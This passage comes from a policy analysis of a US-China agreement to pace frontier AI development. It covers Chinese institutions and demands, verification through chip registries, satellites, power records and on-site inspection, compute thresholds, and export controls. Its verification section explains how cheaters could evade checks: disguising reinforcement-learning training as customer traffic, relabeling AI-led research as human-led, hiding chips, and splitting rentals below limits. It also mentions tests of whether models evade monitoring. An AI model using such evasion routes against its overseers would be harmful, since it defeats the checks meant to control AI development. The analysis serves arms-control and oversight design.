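| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports and technology transfer | Restrict models sent abroad |
| Foreign Ministry | Conducts talks with other governments | Negotiate the text |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department led China's first official AI dialogue with Britain in 2025. Diplomats with arms control experience could help negotiate limits. But SCSP says the planning and industry agencies favor speed, and local officials also gain by building computing infrastructure. SCSP finds little sign in public doctrine that anyone in the Chinese military wants restraint. These groups could try to weaken a commitment even after Xi makes it.

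China would probably need new rules as well. Its binding requirements mostly apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms, but a company that only trains a model for its own research may face few of these requirements. Even publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. Pacing would have to restrict development before a model is released, while companies are using it to build the next one.

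China's lawmakers included AI legislation in their plans for 2025 and 2026 but have not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a dedicated regulator and licenses for high-risk AI activities. Licensing could give the government a legal way to limit research.

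Chinese regulators can act without waiting for such a law. After Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude, the CAC sent officials to question executives and staff at both companies, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. The investigation was about data security, but it shows how quickly the government can send officials into an AI lab when it considers a matter important.

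Judging whether a model is dangerous also takes technical expertise, which some of these agencies lack. The state-affiliated research academy CAICT runs safety assessments, but companies are invited to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Beijing could combine the CAC's authority with the expertise of institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but has not yet created a central body to do so.

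### Second place or a losing race

Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. An equal slowdown would require China to accept second place for as long as the slowdown lasted. Semafor reports that some Chinese officials already resist heavy regulation at home because they fear it would condemn the country to "second-tier status".

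China might also hope to benefit from an American slowdown without joining it. Its companies could catch up while American companies gave up speed to reduce the danger. This would work only if the United States slowed down without an agreement. Bessent says it won't, and if Beijing believes him, the likely alternative to an agreement is that American companies race faster.

That race could leave China much further behind. If all American companies now progress at the doubled rate that METR found at Anthropic, while Chinese companies stay at the old rate, a seven-month gap would grow to 19 months within a year. Both gaps are measured in months of progress at the old rate. The table shows how two kinds of agreement would change this.

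| Case | US speed | Chinese speed | Gap after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 2 | 1 | 19 months of progress |
| Both halve their speed | 1 | 0.5 | 13 months of progress |
| Both accept a maximum speed of 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 months of progress |

An equal percentage cut would slow China and still let the gap grow. A shared maximum speed would not slow China in this example, because only American companies exceed it. If Chinese companies really are far from recursive self-improvement, as Chan says they believe, a limit on it would also restrict the Americans first. Beijing might see that as a good deal. But if Chinese companies were about to accelerate too, the limit would restrict them as much as their rivals.

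Chen's fears give China another reason to accept. If American models can find flaws in China's infrastructure faster than Chinese engineers can fix them, slower American progress would give those engineers more time. China would also save some of the money it spends trying to keep up.

Slower frontier AI development might also help Chinese companies commercially. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Cheap models are easier to sell when the best American ones are only slightly better, and a long slowdown would stop that gap from growing. The strategy relies heavily on open weights, so Beijing might accept a limit on training more readily than a ban on publishing model weights.

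China's refusal of Amodei's package doesn't prove that it would refuse every form of pacing. According to SCSP, Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. But Beijing has never had to answer a formal American offer to slow down, and it might respond differently to one that wasn't designed to preserve the American lead.

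### What Beijing would probably ask in return

China has not published its terms, but judging by its complaints, relief from chip restrictions would probably come first. In a report carried by KPBS, Lizzi C. Lee said each country wants to prevent the other from creating a "tech chokepoint", and that Beijing would ask what cooperation on frontier safety means while Washington restricts its access to frontier compute. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing initially resisted safety talks partly because of export controls. It later agreed because it saw little disadvantage in talking. Slowing down would have real disadvantages, so Beijing would have a stronger reason to ask for something in exchange.

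China would probably also want Washington to stop treating Chinese progress as a danger in itself. That could mean fewer restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and an end to the campaign against distillation, which China's Commerce Ministry calls a common industry practice. The United States could more easily agree to narrow rules against hidden or fraudulent data collection than allow distillation in general, because unrestricted distillation would help China catch up during the slowdown.

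Third, China would demand an equal part in writing the rules. It prefers to work through the United Nations and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, though in 2025 Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the details and timetable vague. Amodei wants democracies to agree among themselves before approaching Beijing, which would be hard to reconcile with this demand. Washington could instead negotiate the central limits with China from the start and invite other countries to join later.

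China's hardest demand to meet would be a chance to catch up. It could ask for a common limit on capability instead of an equal reduction in speed, so that its companies could advance while American ones waited. Once the two countries' models were equally capable, the United States would have given up the lead that Amodei wants to protect. It would still have more compute, so it could run more copies of its models and resume development faster if the agreement failed. That advantage might make the limit tolerable to Washington, but Beijing might not consider the two sides equal unless it also got more chips.

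Former Chinese ambassador Cui Tiankai told a security conference in September that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI because of "a growing need" for cooperation, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Talks would let American officials find out which of these demands are firm. The talks could begin with a shared maximum speed, which would require the least of China now and would not require the United States to give up its lead.

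## How compliance could be checked

A shared speed limit would be hard to enforce because nobody outside a company can see how fast its models are improving. Inspectors would have to check what that speed depends on: chips, the compute used in each training run, experiments, and the research AI does by itself. An agreement could also cover releases.

| What an agreement limits | What outsiders can see | What inspectors inside could see | What they could still miss |
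| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Large data centers | The number and type of chips at declared sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Training compute | Very little | Job records, power use and network traffic | Training disguised as other work |
| Experiments | Very little | Job records and staff accounts of them | Small experiments among thousands of others |
| AI-run research | Nothing | Records of what AI agents did | Work that a company labels as human-led |
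| Releases | Every public release | Models in use inside the company | Weights passed privately to a government |

Model releases are the easiest to check, but AI-run research matters most for recursive self-improvement, and only the companies have data on it. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90%. If an agreement capped the AI-led share at 30%, a company over the cap could relabel some projects as human-led, and inspectors would have to examine individual projects to detect this.

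Even a complete stop can be hard to confirm. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run or will see the run begin. The post still argues that the company moved something, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That may satisfy investors, but the US and Chinese governments would want stronger evidence from each other.

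### Finding the chips

Chips are expensive physical objects that few factories can make, so most verification schemes start with them. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early one in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind language model. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory for an inspector to look at later.
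2. Developers keep detailed records of large training runs. By repeating parts of a run, the inspector can confirm that it produced the weights in the snapshot.
3. Governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can collect a large untracked stock.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight later proposals. All eight track chips in some way, and five include a method for repeating or proving training runs. An agreement has to keep new chips from being diverted, find chips already hidden, and prevent violations at known data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail.

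New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain feasible for years, since nobody can yet hide a factory that can make frontier AI chips. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too, because China can make its own chips without TSMC.

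Once the chips are installed, governments could keep a registry of their owners and locations and send inspectors to verify it. The alternative is a tamper-proof chip that reports its own location, for example by answering coded signals from servers at known places. The response time limits how far the chip can be from the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, June 2025) estimated that such chips were at least two years away. Until they exist, the registry depends on physical inspections, which are politically harder. If inspectors came too rarely to notice chips being removed, declared sites might also need cameras and guarded perimeters.

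Existing chips are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but about a million chips could stay unaccounted for. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that OpenAI had about half that many, 500,000, at the start of 2025. Many of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to small, ordinary owners, and nobody has shown that they sit together in secret data centers. But a million is enough that a registry based on sales records would not rule out a serious hidden project.

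Satellites can narrow the search for large data centers. A data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a 2,000-square-meter building. One automatic classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them.

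Electricity records can help inspectors find sites of about the same size. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Inspectors need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and high use only justifies a closer look, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power. The records can't single out a 100-chip site, because millions of other businesses use at least as much electricity.

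These limits assume that nobody hides their data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that disguised its data centers could perhaps conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000-chip figure for satellites is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors can catch large violations by repeating a random sample of a data center's work. Suppose a company spends 5% of its chip time on forbidden training and hides this with false records. If inspectors pick 60 records at random and repeat the calculations on their own machines, they have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one false record. If the company hides only 1%, they would need about 300 records for the same chance. The sample is useful only if the records cover all the chips' time, so inspectors also need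 power or network meters to show when chips are busy. They must also allow for small differences in results between machines.

An agreement could also restrict the connections between chips. Large training runs require thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a chip serving users mostly works with a few neighbors. Slow links between groups of chips would therefore hinder training more than serving users. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this difference will shrink as researchers learn to train models over slow connections.

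*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments can do without most of these devices. Under the "whole-lab inspection" it proposes, Chinese inspectors would work inside American companies and American inspectors inside Chinese ones. They could question employees, inspect the hardware, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and job logs. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search the records, then examine the jobs that use the most compute to see whether AI agents are doing forbidden research. They could also limit how long agents work on their own and forbid them to start training runs.

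On-site inspection is the best available way to check experiments and AI-run research, which leave almost no trace outside the company doing them. It requires no new technology, but each government would have to give a rival's inspectors free access to its most valuable companies. It also covers only the companies that inspectors know about.

METR has tried a more cooperative kind of check at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR used these to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up. The parties to a pacing agreement would want to know the same about each other.

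But METR was invited, and The New Indian Express contrasts embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who work for the supervisor and not for the bank. It also reports that David Sacks has complained that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Beijing would be unlikely to accept evaluators chosen by an American company. It would want to send its own, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China has no central body to supply them.

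Whistleblowers and spies can reveal what instruments miss, especially a secret site or an order to falsify records. A large project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it, but a small one has fewer potential informants. An engineer who exposed a secret government project in China would also take an enormous personal risk.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
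| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites | Data centers above about 10,000 chips | Small or disguised sites, and all activity inside | In use |
| Power records | Large, steady loads | Small sites and those with private power | Usable if utilities cooperate |
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Chips that never entered the registry | Needs inspections and access to factories |
| Location checks on chips | Chips that have moved | Older chips without the feature | At least two years away in mid-2025 |
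| Repeating sampled work | False records | Chip time with no record | Proposed, with details unfinished |
| Network limits | Large training runs | Training designed for slow links | Proposed, with details unfinished |
| Inspectors in companies | Experiments, AI-run research and training | Secret companies and sites | Needs only political agreement |
| Embedded evaluators | Rate of progress and safety failures | Whatever the company withholds | Started at Anthropic |
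| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects and deliberate deception | Small, tightly guarded projects | In use, with uncertain coverage |

### A data center that claims to serve users

Suppose a Chinese company declares a data center with 100,000 chips and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions, when it is also using some of them to train its next model. Inspectors with full access could check the claim as follows. The numbers are invented.

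1. **Count the chips.** They compare serial numbers with the registry to make sure that none have left or arrived without notice.
2. **Compare the work with the customers.** The company's logs contain enough requests to occupy 60,000 chips, but power meters show 95,000 working. The company must account for the other 35,000.
3. **Measure the network.** A large training run produces heavy, regular traffic among thousands of chips at once. Ordinary service mostly keeps the traffic within small groups.
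4. **Check the weights.** Answering questions leaves a model's weights unchanged, while training keeps altering them. The inspectors take digital fingerprints of the weights on randomly chosen chips and compare them with the fingerprint of the declared model.
5. **Repeat some of the work.** They choose recorded requests at random, run them on the declared model and see whether they get the recorded answers.
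6. **Question people.** They ask engineers what the 35,000 chips are for, separately, and compare the answers with job records and internal messages.

The company may have an innocent explanation, such as spare capacity or permitted safety research. But a conventional training run of this size would probably fail several of the checks.

Reinforcement learning is easier to disguise because much of the work consists of a model attempting problems, which looks like a model answering users. A company could invent customers whose questions were training problems, then send the answers to another site that updated the weights. The network traffic would look normal, and inspectors who repeated the calculations would get matching results. Inspectors would have to trace a sample of requests to real customers. They could also check how often new weights arrive, since a commercial service may keep the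 same model for weeks, while reinforcement learning usually needs new weights far more often.

If the site only generated examples for training a different model, even the weights at the site would stay the same. Fake customers would then be the main clue there, and inspectors would need access to wherever the other model was being trained. This gap affects the kind of training that now uses more than half of American companies' compute.

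Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, inspectors would first try to establish whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. If they couldn't verify this, they would power down the chips and check continuously that they stayed off. A shutdown would be expensive for a company with customers, which gives honest companies a reason to keep good records.

### What arms control suggests

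Past treaties often limited only what the parties could see. The 1972 agreement from the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) capped missiles, which satellites could count. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. By the same logic, an AI agreement would start with large data centers and leave out small experiments. A limit on recursive self-improvement is more like a ban on underground tests, because satellites can't see the activity it covers.

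The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that are hard to detect, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons program. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites this convention and the Washington Naval Treaty as warnings. It supports talks but opposes any agreement that would limit American companies. The Soviet breach is strong evidence against relying on promises, but weaker evidence against an agreement with inspectors. In both biology and AI, however, the same equipment can do permitted and forbidden work, which makes inspection harder.

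Rivals have accepted very intrusive inspections. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) cites the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed containers big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Whole-lab inspection would be more intrusive, because someone who reads an AI company's code and messages could learn a great deal about building its models, whereas a missile inspector could check a container without learning how to build the missile.

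Panda also distinguishes two jobs that AI writers tend to treat as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian programs to weapons, while arms control inspectors check that countries keep their promises to each other. Inspecting data centers resembles the agency's job, because inspectors want to know whether anyone has diverted chips from running AI models to training them. But the United States and China would not rely on a neutral agency alone, since each would want to check the other's compliance itself.

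People disagree about whether technology or politics is the main obstacle to verification. The Center for Humane Technology argues that nuclear limits became possible when someone built the means to verify them, and that AI now needs the same. Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and expects the same for AI. The 1963 treaty supports the Center's view, since the parties left out what they couldn't detect. Panda's view fits the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Its inspection methods worked, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Albertson (2026) recounts this in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, and wants the next treaty to focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits.

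Occasional inspections would probably be too slow for AI. A country needs months or years to build missiles, but a company can switch a data center from serving users to training models with a few commands. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, concludes that historical inspection regimes are not enough and suggests continuous monitoring, with inspectors visiting when something looks abnormal. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), another piece in the series, warns against treating all verification tools as equal. A treaty could look strict because it allows many visits, yet detect very little if inspectors see the wrong rooms.

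The founders of Gladstone AI, a company that assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government, asked leading arms control negotiators about the prospects for a US-China AI treaty. The negotiators think there won't be one, according to the title of the founders' analysis. Jeremie Harris, one of the founders, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He and his brother Edouard expect Trump and Xi to make a deal themselves after an AI disaster kills people. Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long power failure that affects 93 million people and causes two million deaths.

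US-Soviet nuclear talks are a precedent for agreement after a scare. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they produced nothing substantial before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but nine months after it the two countries had a hotline and a partial test ban. The Council thinks China is skeptical about arms control partly because it was not part of that crisis. One case isn't enough to show that agreement requires a disaster, and a disaster might equally lead each government to blame the other.

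Jeremie Harris also says that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. AI Frontiers disagrees, because it would rely on human inspectors. They are partly talking about different problems. Inspectors can check a company that lets them in, but confidence that no secret project exists requires finding hidden chips. Either way, a deal made in the weeks after a disaster would have to use whatever methods were ready.

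Panda wants experts to prepare these methods now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification specialists. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly held joint experiments at their nuclear test sites. For AI, each country could open one data center that runs only old models and let the other's inspectors try to catch a staged violation. Both countries would learn which checks work without first slowing AI development.

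### Why limits on compute weaken

An agreement that limits training compute has to say how much is too much. The answer determines how small a secret site could break the rule. According to Transformer, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would tie up at least 200,000 H100 chips for about three months. Scaling this down gives the number of chips that could exceed various limits in six months:

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to exceed it in six months | What such a site looks like |
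| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | Difficult to hide |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites unless disguised |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hotel or hospital |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | A 12-meter container |

The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because 200,000 was a minimum. But the pattern explains why a strict limit is so hard to verify, since inspectors checking the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be looking for a shipping container.

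Frontier models already need less compute than many people assumed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, and that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the events at Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This would cover more of the dangerous models, but a secret site could break the rule with a tenth as many chips.

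Algorithms will keep improving. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every six months, a model that takes 10,000 hidden chips six months to train today would take them about six weeks a year from now, and about 11 days a year after that. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the compute limit to cover the same dangers, until the sites became too small for inspectors to find. But a hidden project would need more than training compute. It would also have to run experiments and find skilled people, so it could not repeat its rivals' best training run on the first attempt.

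In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that companies track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss falls as predictions improve, whether the improvement comes from more chips or better algorithms. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

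Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, above all that it ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

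| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among the companies not to go below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz adds that loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes companies hard to compare. Inspectors could require everyone to use the same hidden test text, but that wouldn't solve the problem of reinforcement learning.

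A limit on pretraining could also push research in an unwelcome direction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Kaplan's argument that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. They might then advance quickly when the limit rose. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI.

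Kaplan would combine several measures: the abilities of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside companies, and a wait before companies use a new model to build its successor. These are closer to what a pacing agreement is meant to control than FLOP or loss are. But satellites can't observe any of them, so an agreement based on them would require much deeper access to companies.

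### What inspectors might learn

Giving inspectors deep access exposes secrets, which in AI can shorten the American lead. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A Chinese inspector at Anthropic could see in full what drives the speedup.

In the earlier example with a three-month reserve, an agreement that slowed China to three-quarter speed raised the American delay from four months to eight. If inspections leaked methods worth two months of progress to China, the delay would fall back to four months, the same as with no agreement. But if American officials also cut the reserve to one month because of the inspections, the delay would return to eight months despite the leak.

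AI Frontiers argues that inspections would reveal little that spies could not already steal. Employees move between companies, discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards and may be open to bribes, and attackers can get in through software or hardware suppliers. This describes current security fairly, but it is a weak reason to give inspectors unrestricted access. Inspectors could ask engineers to explain what they see, whereas spies get fragments that they may misunderstand. The argument also gets weaker if companies use the time they gain from pacing to improve their security.

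Governments could limit what inspectors see. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. An American company could use such a method to prove that the records of its computing jobs contained no training run above the limit. Chinese inspectors would learn whether the company had complied without seeing its code.

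These methods protect data, but they can't prove that the records are complete. A government could also attack the monitoring hardware. AI Frontiers acknowledges that skilled attackers might extract secret keys from the devices or use lasers to alter individual bits. A reasonable compromise would use meters and cryptographic checks for routine monitoring, and let inspectors into sensitive rooms only when those checks revealed a problem. The inspectors could work on the company's own computers and take out only an agreed report. This would reduce leaks but not eliminate them, because inspectors would still remember some of what they saw.

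### How much cheating an agreement could survive

Verification has to keep secret work small enough that China's overall AI research stays well below full speed, which doesn't require finding every chip. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A developer limited to a quarter of its chips would therefore work at about half speed.

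Suppose the leading Chinese developer has 200,000 chips and an agreement leaves it 50,000, while American companies also slow to half speed. The lead is seven months, and Washington wants to keep three. The developer then adds hidden chips and uses them as well as if they were in its main data center:

| Hidden chips | Real Chinese speed | Pacing window | Delay gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | No limit from the lead | 6 months for every year it lasts |
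| 10,000 | 0.55 | 84 months | 42 months |
| 20,000 | 0.59 | 44 months | 22 months |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 0.87 | 11 months | 5 months |
| 150,000 | 1.00 | 8 months | 4 months |

The last row is the same as having no agreement. Every smaller violation leaves the United States with more time than it would have had alone, though 100,000 hidden chips would remove nearly all the benefit. The smallest sites, which satellites can't find, do fairly little harm in this example. The dangerous sites have between 50,000 and 100,000 chips, and sites that size are difficult but perhaps not impossible to hide.

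Better algorithms would make each hidden chip more useful, and automated research could do this suddenly. If automation doubled the speed of Chinese research and inspectors missed it, the window with 20,000 hidden chips would shrink from 44 months to about six months. Without an agreement, the same acceleration would leave less than three months. With or without an agreement, a theft of American model weights could end the window at once, and counting chips would not prevent the theft.

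American officials would not know which row applied. Panda warns that uncertainty about a rival leads governments to plan for the worst, and here the worst case is the largest site that inspectors can't rule out. If that site held 50,000 chips, cautious officials would count on a delay of ten months. If better detection ruled out everything above 20,000, they could count on 22 months, even if China had never hidden any chips. Chinese officials would have to do the same calculation about American companies, which have many more chips to hide.

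## Export controls as leverage and as obstacle

Export controls would make a pacing agreement easier to verify, because inspectors wouldn't have to look for chips that never reached China. But the controls may also make an agreement harder to negotiate. Amodei wants Washington to cut off China's supply of advanced chips while negotiating with Beijing, and people disagree about whether the cutoff would help the talks or ruin them.

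Supporters of export controls think they slow Chinese developers with or without an agreement, which leaves more time for pacing, and also give Beijing something to gain by bargaining. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2 analysis of US technology controls, Anthropic and its allies reason that if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can risk pacing itself only if China slows down at the same time.

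Critics think export controls convince Beijing that safety is a pretext for containment, push China to make its own chips, and take away something Washington could have traded. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. He said talks on sensitive technology first require mutual political trust.

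The argument about self-reliance depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who would tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain if AI were about to accelerate toward superintelligence. If progress levels off for a long time, selling chips does less harm and China has time to replace them with its own. People who want pacing mostly expect acceleration within a few years, so they have less reason to worry about what Chinese factories could make in the 2030s.

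Those factories are far behind for now. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's output would equal only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under the very aggressive assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its main chip programs years before the controls, so China would probably pursue self-reliance even without them.

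### The rule on overseas data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent them in a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. On November 16, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule meant to end these rentals. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

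Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center that gives a company headquartered in China computing capacity above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. By the figures in the previous section, 750 H100s could complete a training run of nearly 10^25 FLOP in six months, so the limit is fairly strict.

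The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that reports its shipments. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the four Asian countries had become the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. A third part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's.

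The rule still has several gaps. McGuire considers it good but imperfect. ChinaTalk warns that Chinese customers could start renting from data centers near Washington instead, because the rule doesn't cover data centers inside the US. The limit applies to each data center or linked group of data centers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company might therefore rent slightly less than the limit from many unconnected operators. This would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for serving users or generating training examples.

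The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress has not yet passed the bill. If a court decided that BIS had exceeded its powers, China could regain much of its rented compute during an American slowdown.

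### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Enforcement also depends on the government's willingness to act. In 2024, US investigators began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List, the government's export blacklist. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the listing stalled for months even though Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted it.

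In November 2026, leaks revealed that Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. He resigned, but Nvidia's directors reinstated him about a week later, after Trump assured them that his return posed no threat to national security. Hours later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The department will generally refuse applications to supply them, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

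Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, which owns one of the other listed companies, also denies wrongdoing and called that company's listing "erroneous," according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. McGuire notes that Megaspeed's listing omits the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods that contain American technology, but BIS says that nobody may now send Megaspeed advanced AI chips, wherever they were made.

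The rule on data centers had a similar history. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for months for action against China's access to American chips, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers opposed to a trade conflict slowed the process. Bessent prevailed only after the scandal broke, hours before the president left for Asia. GZERO Media argues in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* that the administration still designed the rule to avoid antagonizing Beijing too much.

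Export controls work as leverage only if Beijing believes they will tighten when it refuses a deal and loosen when it accepts one. In November they tightened because of a scandal unrelated to pacing. Beijing could reasonably conclude that American chip policy depends on who has Trump's attention and restraint by Chinese companies would not change it.

Investors expected the rule to hurt. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that the renewed controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. That would be surprisingly fast, because data centers with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. The column also argues that renting chips abroad had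 drawn Chinese business away from domestic chipmakers. This is plausible, but China is already short of AI chips, so its chipmakers are limited more by production capacity than by demand.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

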